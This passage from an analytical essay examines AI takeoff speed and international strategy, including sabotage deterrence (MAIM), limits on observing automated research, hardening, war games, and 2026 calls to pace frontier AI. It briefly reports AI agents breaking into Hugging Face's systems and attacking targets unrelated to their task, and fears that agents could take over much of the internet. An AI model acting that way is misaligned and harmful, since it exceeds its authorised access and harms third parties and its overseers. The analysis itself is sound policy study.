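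Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm elsewhere, so that even a successful project would not be worth it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that denial tends to be more stable than punishment. But denial may deter nobody unless failure is almost certain.

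MAIM also works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most developers is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Rivals must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots, and each must know roughly what would provoke the other. The proposal recommends inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

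### What Belmar would have to observe, and by when

Hendrycks's example of a red line, an activity that would justify sabotage, is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He calls this an intelligence recursion, as distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people. To enforce that line, Belmar would need to know that AI in Arden had taken over the research, where the work was running, and whether an attack would interrupt it for long enough to matter. It would need to know all this while an attack could still succeed:

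time to notice + time to decide + time to attack < time until Arden can block the attack

Suppose Arden can block an attack once its progress reaches ten times the starting pace, which takes 17 months on the fast path described earlier. If a spy reported the start of full automation at once, Belmar would have nearly all of that time to decide and attack. If Belmar had to infer the change from the trend in Arden's test scores, it would need about a year, leaving five months. In the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff lasts four months, so Belmar would detect the change too late if it relied on the trend.

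Belmar can enforce this red line without measuring takeoff speed, which is an important advantage. But Arden would cross the line in a slow takeoff as well as a fast one, since it hands all its research to AI in both, and Belmar would attack either way. In the slow takeoff, progress fades after the handover, so Belmar would be risking a war over a project that was not about to leave it behind.

Arden could also gain a great deal without crossing the line into automated research. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled while people and AI still did most of the work together. Belmar could fall further behind for months while Arden truthfully denied that it had automated its research.

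### What outsiders can see

Satellites can find large data centres. Power supplies and chip purchases show roughly how much computing a country can do. The table compares these signs with others that are more informative about takeoff.

| Sign | What Belmar could learn from outside | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Location and approximate size | Who uses the chips, and for what |
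| Power use | Roughly how hard a site is working | Whether it is training models, serving customers or doing research |
| Chip purchases | A limit on total computing power | How much of it AI researchers use |
| Released models and papers | What Arden could do some months ago | What its internal models can do |
| New algorithms | Little, unless Arden publishes them or a spy obtains them | How much they improve efficiency |
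| Automation of research | What staff or company reports reveal | How much people still decide, and whether progress will accelerate |

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the first three signs might hardly change. Satellites, for example, could not have detected the 100-fold growth in the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding models. Counting chips can show Belmar which countries are capable of a fast takeoff, but not whether a takeoff has begun.

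In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes this his main objection to MAIM. He argues that the proposal relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres, when algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. Observers might therefore see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design and fail to act.

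Arnold's example of a missed advance is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials under both Biden and Trump. It shows that observers can overlook progress in algorithms even at a company that publishes much of its work. DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders, however, and a leader pulling ahead in secret would be harder to detect because it would have no reason to publish a model like R1.

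Physical evidence does not always settle such questions either. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, aircraft carrying special paper filters collected radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet nuclear test, but some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had a bomb until they saw further intelligence. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of the filters for detecting superintelligence, and that people may recognise it only gradually.

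Spies could fill some of these gaps. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China because American developers protect their secrets poorly, although there are at least a dozen of them to watch. Chinese developers release more of their models openly but are probably harder to infiltrate. Either government might spread false information to make its progress look slower. Arden also has reason to treat all spying as an attempt to steal its methods.

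### Whether mistakes would lead to attacks

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three researchers at RAND, warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, unable to tell when the danger had arrived. Arnold describes how this could give each side a reason to attack pre-emptively. If Arden thinks Belmar will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, Arden may attack first, and Belmar can foresee that.

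Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue an agreed ladder of responses, regular talks and inspections would make a hasty attack less likely. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' projects by other means.

They are right that Belmar's reasons to attack do not depend on anyone adopting MAIM. But a government that adopts it will also prepare cheaper and less visible ways to attack, and a cheaper attack is worth making on weaker evidence. In a slow takeoff, inspections and talks might outweigh this effect, because the two sides would have years to correct misunderstandings. In a fast takeoff, the means of sabotage could be ready before the inspections were, and the reply would fail.

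Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. The growth models described earlier broadly support them, but those models' estimates are very uncertain, and months are enough time to respond only if Belmar notices the takeoff quickly. Their reply therefore holds if takeoff is slow, or if it is fast and a well-placed spy reports it early, but not if it lasts four months and Belmar has only public data.

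In IAPS's analysis of MAIM, Oscar Delaney points out that China may not notice a very fast takeoff in time to respond, but would have no reason to sabotage one so slow that the United States never gains a decisive lead. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China enough time. MAIM is therefore most plausible at intermediate speeds, though neither government can know beforehand whether takeoff will fall in that range.

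### Whether a vague red line can deter

Even with good intelligence, Belmar might never see a clear violation. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, warns of "salami slicing", in which Arden advances by steps each too small to justify an attack. AI's share of the research work at Anthropic has grown quickly, but nobody could name a percentage at which assistance clearly becomes automation.

MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model can do. A model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it. Developers can then improve the model further with better tools or more training. A red line covering all these routes would have to restrict much ordinary AI development.

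Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can deter without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. Laws influence what people do even when they contain undefined words such as "reasonable". Governments could begin with a rough line, clarify it in talks, and use minor sabotage as a warning if talks failed.

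This answers the claim that deterrence needs an exact threshold. But a country whose power grid has failed knows that something has happened, whereas Belmar might not know that Arden had automated its research. Uncertainty about how Belmar would respond can deter Arden, but Belmar's uncertainty about what Arden has done mainly makes it harder for Belmar to respond correctly.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, since the risk of disruption is enough to discourage a project. But after an anonymous attack, Arden would not know whose line it had crossed or how to avoid the next attack. To send a warning, Belmar has to give up some of its anonymity and risk retaliation.

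Gradual warnings could work in a slow takeoff, because each government would see how the other reacted before much had changed. In a fast takeoff, Arden might pass from assisted research to a large lead while diplomats were still discussing what the first incident meant. A fast takeoff would also leave little time for public attitudes to change. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

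### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Attackers would also struggle to reach all the hardware, which differs from site to site. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. According to the essay, covert sabotage in war games slowed both countries but stopped neither.

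The growth model used earlier, in which the number of AI researchers depends on the number of chips, can be used to estimate how long an attack would delay Arden. Suppose Belmar attacks a year after full automation on the fast path, when Arden is five months from the tenfold pace. Destroying half of Arden's chips would at most double the time Arden needs for the same software progress, from five months to ten. The delay would be shorter if researchers duplicate one another's work, because losing half of them would then slow progress by less than half. Destroying 11 per cent of the chips would add less than a month.

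A five-month delay would cancel most of Arden's six-month lead, so sabotage can be useful even if, as MIRI argues, it only delays a project. Belmar might nearly catch up if Arden could not replace the chips and did not strike back. A delay of less than a month would hardly matter. The covert methods that carry the least risk of war may therefore also be the least likely to work.

Arden's response to sabotage matters as much as the damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government might decide against sabotage because it considers American dominance less terrible than nuclear war. The victim of sabotage could still retaliate even though, as Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say, MAIM does not work through retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. Belmar's threat is credible only if Belmar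 would accept that risk.

Rehman and his co-authors raise a different problem, which is that the threat gives Arden little reason to stop voluntarily. Arden loses its project whether it abandons the project or Belmar destroys it. The threat may even give Arden a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to Arden, and a failed project is worth nothing. If stopping is also worth nothing, Arden will try for dominance however small its chance of success. If Belmar offers to limit its own AI work in return, and Arden values the resulting balance at 30, Arden will stop unless its chance of success is above 30 per cent. The threat of sabotage lowers that chance, but only the offer makes stopping attractive. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI development if it were worried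 enough to sabotage America's.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Arden would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less threatening ways to develop AI, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. In a slow takeoff, these setbacks could add up over several years. In a fast one, Arden might accept them all for a few months because the prize would come soon, and it could learn from the warnings how little time it had.

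Based on these considerations, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, and a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that MAIM can be less likely than not even when each step it depends on is plausible.

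### Inspections and earlier red lines

Verification could make MAIM less dependent on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that reports where chips are. Knowing where Arden's chips were would make it harder for Arden to run a hidden site. Inspectors who could also examine what the chips were doing might distinguish a chatbot service from automated research, which would prevent some false alarms.

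Arnold objects that AI-assisted inspection does not exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the important thresholds. Access also would not guarantee a clear answer. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. Inspectors from a rival state would probably see less and have more reason to suspect deception.

MIRI finds MAIM's way of obtaining inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade Arden to accept them, but Belmar cannot make a precise threat until inspections show what Arden is doing. Belmar could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to develop more gradually, with ordinary spying and limited threats leading to agreements that inspectors can check. That is a reasonable answer if takeoff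 is slow, but a fast takeoff could be over before the two sides reached an agreement.

Declared red lines would help most if they referred to things inspectors can count. Arden and Belmar could, for example, agree to report how much of their research computing power runs AI agents, and to hold talks if the share passed a set level. An inspector would still need company records to check the figure. But any dispute would at least be about a number, and the two governments could agree in advance that passing the set level would lead to an inspection rather than an attack.

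MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. These are easier to see and leave more time to respond, even if takeoff is fast. But the rule would delay many benefits of AI, and it would have to limit existing chips as well as new ones, because a software-driven explosion needs no new chips. States that regard AI as essential to their economies might find such a line hard to accept, and it would not work as a deterrent if no state accepted it.

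MIRI's proposal partly resembles a 2023 article by Yudkowsky, which called for an international moratorium on frontier AI that its members would be willing to enforce by bombing a data centre that violated it. An agreed moratorium would give states a common rule and a reason to monitor compliance, whereas under MAIM each government could decide for itself what was intolerable.

### Strategies that leave takeoff speed open

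RAND researchers have proposed several alternatives that do not require Belmar to identify the moment of danger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the premise that avoiding disaster on the way to AGI matters more than winning a race to it. They propose making the American AI industry better able to survive attack and developing defences against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy neither speeds up nor slows down AI development.

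The name "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant surviving it without having to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that in the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s their forces could survive a first strike, so leaders had more time to think in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller compare the route to AGI to unmapped river rapids, where the crew cannot see far ahead or control the current but can keep the boat upright.

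The earlier example, in which Arden's power grows within a year, shows the value of this approach. Belmar loses 28.5 units if it does nothing and the shift comes, and 20 if it attacks. Suppose Belmar could instead spend 3 units on defences that halve its loss from the shift.

| Belmar's estimate that the shift is coming | Expected loss if it does nothing | Loss if it attacks | Expected loss if it defends |
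|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 14.3 | 20 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 22.8 | 20 | 14.4 |
| 100% | 28.5 | 20 | 17.3 |

Without defences, Belmar has reason to attack once it is about 70 per cent sure of the shift. With defences, it does better not to attack even if it is certain. If the takeoff turns out to be slow, Belmar has wasted 3 units on defences but has not started a war. Defence therefore depends much less than attack on forecasting takeoff speed.

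Speed still matters. In the example, the defences must remove at least 40 per cent of the loss to rule out an attack at every level of confidence, and they must be ready in time. Belmar can isolate its nuclear command systems and repair its software before takeoff begins, but it cannot prepare for a weapon that nobody has imagined. A very fast takeoff might produce such weapons before Belmar could adapt.

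*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" that combines resilience with restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, and keep investing in AI so that neither fell far behind. He argues that MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, rather than on constant threats to attack first.

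Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields much sooner than others, in which case neither side will face a sudden choice between attack and defeat. If he is wrong, Belmar will have little confidence in Arden's promise, and keeping pace may be impossible. The promise therefore depends on a slow takeoff more than any other part of his strategy, while better protection for hospitals, power grids and computer networks would be useful at any speed.

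Some agreements could also hold even if governments disagree about takeoff. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) points to the November 2024 joint statement by the United States and China that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement was modest and included no inspections, but agreement was easier because neither government had to slow its AI research or reveal how advanced that research was.

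*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) makes a similar argument, recommending resilience because experts disagree so strongly about the speed of AI progress. Another RAND paper suggests that a country that doesn't reach advanced AI first could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption. That is plausible if takeoff leaves several countries able to compete, but not if the first country to get there can stop the others from recovering.

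### Keeping several strategies possible

Given this uncertainty, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (Chessen, 2026) advises the United States not to commit to any single strategy yet. Its "Freedom of Action" approach compares seven strategies, including a worldwide moratorium, joint development with China, American dominance and rapid acceleration. Each relies on unconfirmed assumptions. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) lists the five uncertainties that would have to be resolved to choose among them.

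| Unresolved question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people coexist with advanced AI? | Building and deploying it is more attractive | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can states cooperate to restrain AI? | Agreed limits are possible | Limits require coercion |
| Can one state gain a decisive lead? | Seeking dominance alone may make sense | No state can dictate terms |
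| Can states suppress a rival's programme? | Deterrence is possible | Rivals can continue despite threats |

MAIM makes sense only if a lead in AI can be decisive and sabotage can stop rivals from continuing. A faster takeoff makes such a lead more likely but leaves less time to stop the project that is gaining it. RAND's "Deterrence" option goes further than MAIM, because the United States would halt its own most advanced AI work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes.

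Until the answers are clearer, Freedom of Action proposes funding measures that several strategies need. These include better information about AI at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, research on AI safety, emergency plans and more adaptable security agencies. For instance, a government that had already developed verification technology could agree to a pause quickly if evidence of a fast takeoff appeared. Without it, a pause might not be possible even if both sides wanted one.

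Keeping options open costs money, and Clark thinks the United States is mostly pursuing acceleration while neglecting the other options. It also requires deciding when to stop waiting. Chessen warns that committing too early or too late removes options. The right moment depends on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, a government could spend the whole period gathering information and then find that agreed limits were no longer possible. A government following Freedom of Action therefore needs less foresight at first than it would under MAIM, but almost as much when it has to commit.

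### Why hardening a project could bring an attack forward

Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium both recommend protecting AI projects against attack, whereas MAIM depends on leaving them vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare such protection to ballistic missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972, partly because a country that could block retaliation might feel free to strike first. Similarly, a data centre that nobody can sabotage could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

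Hardening can also end the period in which an attack would work. In the earlier example, Belmar was 80 per cent sure of the coming shift, and did better to wait for clear evidence if it had at least a 41 per cent chance of acting in time. Suppose that chance is 60 per cent today but will fall to 20 per cent once Arden has moved its chips into protected underground sites. Belmar then has reason to attack before the move is finished, even though it has learned nothing new about Arden's AI.

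If Belmar were only 50 per cent sure that takeoff would be fast, it would still do better not to attack. Hardening is therefore most dangerous late in a race, when a rival is already nearly convinced of a fast takeoff, and would be less alarming several years earlier. Large underground data centres would take considerable time and money to build, so a government that waited for proof of a fast takeoff would probably start building when doing so was most likely to provoke an attack.

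Mazarr argues that once hardening is complete and neither side can cripple the other's AI industry, neither has much to gain from trying, and false alarms become less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are more concerned with the period before hardening is complete, and with what a protected leader might do afterwards. Both arguments can be correct, because hardening can raise the risk of war while it is under way even if it lowers that risk in the end.

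Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if it lacked clear red lines. Secrecy would make a preventive attack harder to plan, but it would also hide evidence that might persuade China to wait. Mazarr's version, which pairs hardening with reassurance and openness, gives a rival less reason to assume the worst.

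Protecting against theft creates a similar conflict. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it without missiles. A reader of Wildeford and Delaney's essay describes stealing a model as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But weak security would also let in criminals and other governments, and a thief who could run the stolen model might use it to start their own takeoff.

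Arden can reduce the danger by first protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems, which helps it survive an attack without making it any safer for Arden to seek dominance. If it also hardens its AI projects, it could do so early, let Belmar inspect them, and accept Belmar doing the same.

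## War games and what governments and companies have done

No government has yet faced an AI takeoff, so it is hard to know whether governments would accept such inspections. Researchers have used war games to explore what people might do in that position. In 2026, companies and governments also began to respond to the possibility of a takeoff, or to explain why they would not.

### Simulated races

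Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players lead governments and technology companies that compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on its organisers' experience of running 43 games over four years. The organisers found that races made the simulated world less stable. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings are the organisers' impressions, so they do not show how much any one condition changed the outcome.

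The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while it was writing *AI 2027*. Players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of the leading developer and the AI systems. The exercises helped shape the scenario, so similarities between the two don't independently support either. The exercises also assume that AI improves quickly, which makes them useful for studying how people might respond to a fast takeoff, but not for estimating how likely one is.

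RAND's Breakwater game, from April 2026, varies players' beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. If players choose differently when only the expected date changes, the belief is probably the cause. But a player who expects advanced AI soon may still think a rival who is behind would have years to catch up. To study takeoff speed, designers would have to tell some players that a six-month lead will be decisive, tell others that it will not, and leave a third group unsure.

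In another RAND game, players advised the US president during a cyberattack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. Something similar has since happened on a smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). If Arden's AI broke into a Belmar power company by accident, Belmar might mistake it for the start of a war.

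War games are better at revealing misunderstandings like this than at predicting how often leaders would attack. Players do not risk their own lives or their countries, and an American playing a Chinese leader may get that leader's beliefs wrong. Too few games have also been played to measure how often leaders would make rare decisions. Even if nobody had attacked in 25 independent games, the true rate of attack could still be as high as 11 per cent of games.

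### Developers ask for a slower pace

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that nobody could predict exactly how much automated research would accelerate AI progress, but that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

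The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about takeoff speed could sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Fist and Khan take a similar position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want governments to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

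Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

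He proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that the companies were still investing heavily in more capable models.

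OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The next day, the heads of several large technology companies signed a White House accord. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, they promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and none of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its AI.

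### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended, and said it would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable.

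Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Median delay to AI capabilities |
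|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for the researcher, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low, and all of them come from a model with wide uncertainty. Still, at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, losing six weeks of progress would leave the time horizon of Anthropic's models about 23 per cent shorter than it would otherwise be, while losing three days would leave it less than 2 per cent shorter. A rival that took the announcement to mean six weeks of lost progress would therefore greatly overestimate how much it had gained.

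The waiting periods do more because they lengthen every turn of the feedback loop. If a turn takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15 per cent longer. If AI shortens the turn to two weeks, the same wait doubles it. A fixed wait also sets a minimum time per turn, which, by Ord's proof, rules out growth with a vertical asymptote. But the wait has these effects only if the rule covers every important improvement, including better tools built around an existing model. In his estimate for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it applies to every small improvement.

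Amodei wants American law to require the longer wait, which would initially be 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

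Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland expects the work to take many more years and thinks the American lead is far too short for that. Even a year or two is longer than most of the range Amodei gives for the lead over China, so if only the United States slowed down for that long, it might use up its whole lead.

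Amodei also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips and copying American models, which could lengthen America's lead and make an American slowdown safer. But these measures make the proposal look hostile in Beijing. The state-owned newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

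### Whether outsiders can believe the delay

Tech Trenches' essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

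The essay adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The documents described the delay as a business risk, but after the sale it was presented as an example of safety leadership. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less impressive but more believable, since a false statement to investors could have legal consequences. The essay accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

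Investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt Anthropic. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds were also due to buy them that day. The delay could still hurt the company later, but a sacrifice that clearly slowed it down would give a rival stronger evidence of restraint.

Evaluators inside the company could confirm dates that outsiders cannot see. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's redacted findings on Anthropic show how much such evaluations can leave out. Belmar would also still have to trust Arden's evaluators.

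### What Washington says about winning

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal the day after it appeared. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, he accepted that the government could put guardrails on AI but said many people were exaggerating the danger. At the signing of the White House accord, he added that there would probably be no second place.

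Taken literally, these remarks describe a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Believing this makes both racing and preventive attack more tempting. The remarks are also nearly the opposite of Karl Mueller's advice not to exaggerate AI's military potential.

Trump also claims a longer lead than most analysts do. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying it is a year or more, possibly two, while CAISI, part of his own government, had estimated about eight months in the spring. He said the United States would not slow down because it was far ahead and wanted to stay there. In the race models, however, a leader with a large lead can be more careful. Amodei and Trump both want to keep the American lead, but Amodei would give up some of it for safety.

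Trump and President Xi Jinping of China nevertheless set up a dialogue at their September summit in Washington on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's government confirmed both. The channel could help Arden explain that an attack on Belmar's computers was an accident, if Belmar believed the explanation. It would reveal little about the pace of AI research, and Trump said he did not want to open American AI to China.

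They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved when AI is used in military decisions, and that AI should not undertake major military actions by itself. According to the less specific Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

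The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting he had promised to oppose any global regulation that might control or stifle AI. Both statements can be true if the guardrails cover military use but not AI research. Neither is evidence that either government has agreed to slow AI development.

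### What Beijing says about an intelligence explosion

Four days before Trump's remark, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that after an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (reported in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

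More cautious readers point out that the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that it does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also read its term 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", which need not mean AI that rapidly improves itself. The article therefore shows that the Party allows discussion of the danger in an important journal, but not that Xi expects a fast takeoff.

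Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports on a September article by Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security. Chen warned of threats to the Party's hold on power, cyberattacks on important infrastructure and large-scale foreign spying, and named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new dangers. He called for tighter Party control and for military competition with countries such as the United States.

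The legal scholar Henry Gao takes this to mean that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and will not trade political security for an international agreement. That reading is plausible, but the head of a security ministry also has reason to emphasise threats that would give the ministry more authority. Chen's concerns also don't require a fast takeoff, because today's models can already help with propaganda, spying and cyberattacks.

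Statements by Chinese developers bear more directly on takeoff speed. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist treats self-improving AI as an obvious idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match people but do not yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, they expect takeoff to begin but are not yet convinced that it will lead quickly to superintelligence.

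### Statements, actions and beliefs

Leaders have reasons to say things they do not believe. Trump might stress the race to please voters, to resist regulation or to discourage China. Xi might call for international cooperation because he fears AI, because China is behind, or because he wants influence over the rules. Actions that require leaders to give something up are better evidence of what they believe, though these too can have several explanations.

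In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which is good evidence that Washington wants to keep its lead even when doing so causes friction. It doesn't show whether officials expect the lead to become decisive within months or simply want American companies to stay ahead.

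China's spending also suggests what its leaders expected. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Chinese policy concentrated on using AI in industry, health care and robotics, while Washington was more likely to talk of a race to AGI. Some Chinese support was also wasteful, including the way chips were distributed to companies. A government that expected a decisive takeoff within a year or two would have strong reason to give its scarce chips to its best developers. Chinese leaders therefore probably did not expect such a takeoff in mid-2025, but this evidence is well over a year old.

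If Chinese leaders still doubt that takeoff will be fast, they have little reason to attack an American AI project. In the earlier example of a one-year shift in power, suppose Belmar raised its estimate of the probability of the shift from 10 to 40 per cent. It would have more reason to build defences and spy on Arden, but its estimate would still be far below the 70 per cent at which an attack could make sense.

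That estimate could change quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic led experienced forecasters to bring their dates forward within weeks. A government might react as strongly if one of its developers began to automate research, or if it received intelligence from inside an American company. Beijing would not need to wait for public benchmarks, so outsiders might not know that its beliefs had changed.

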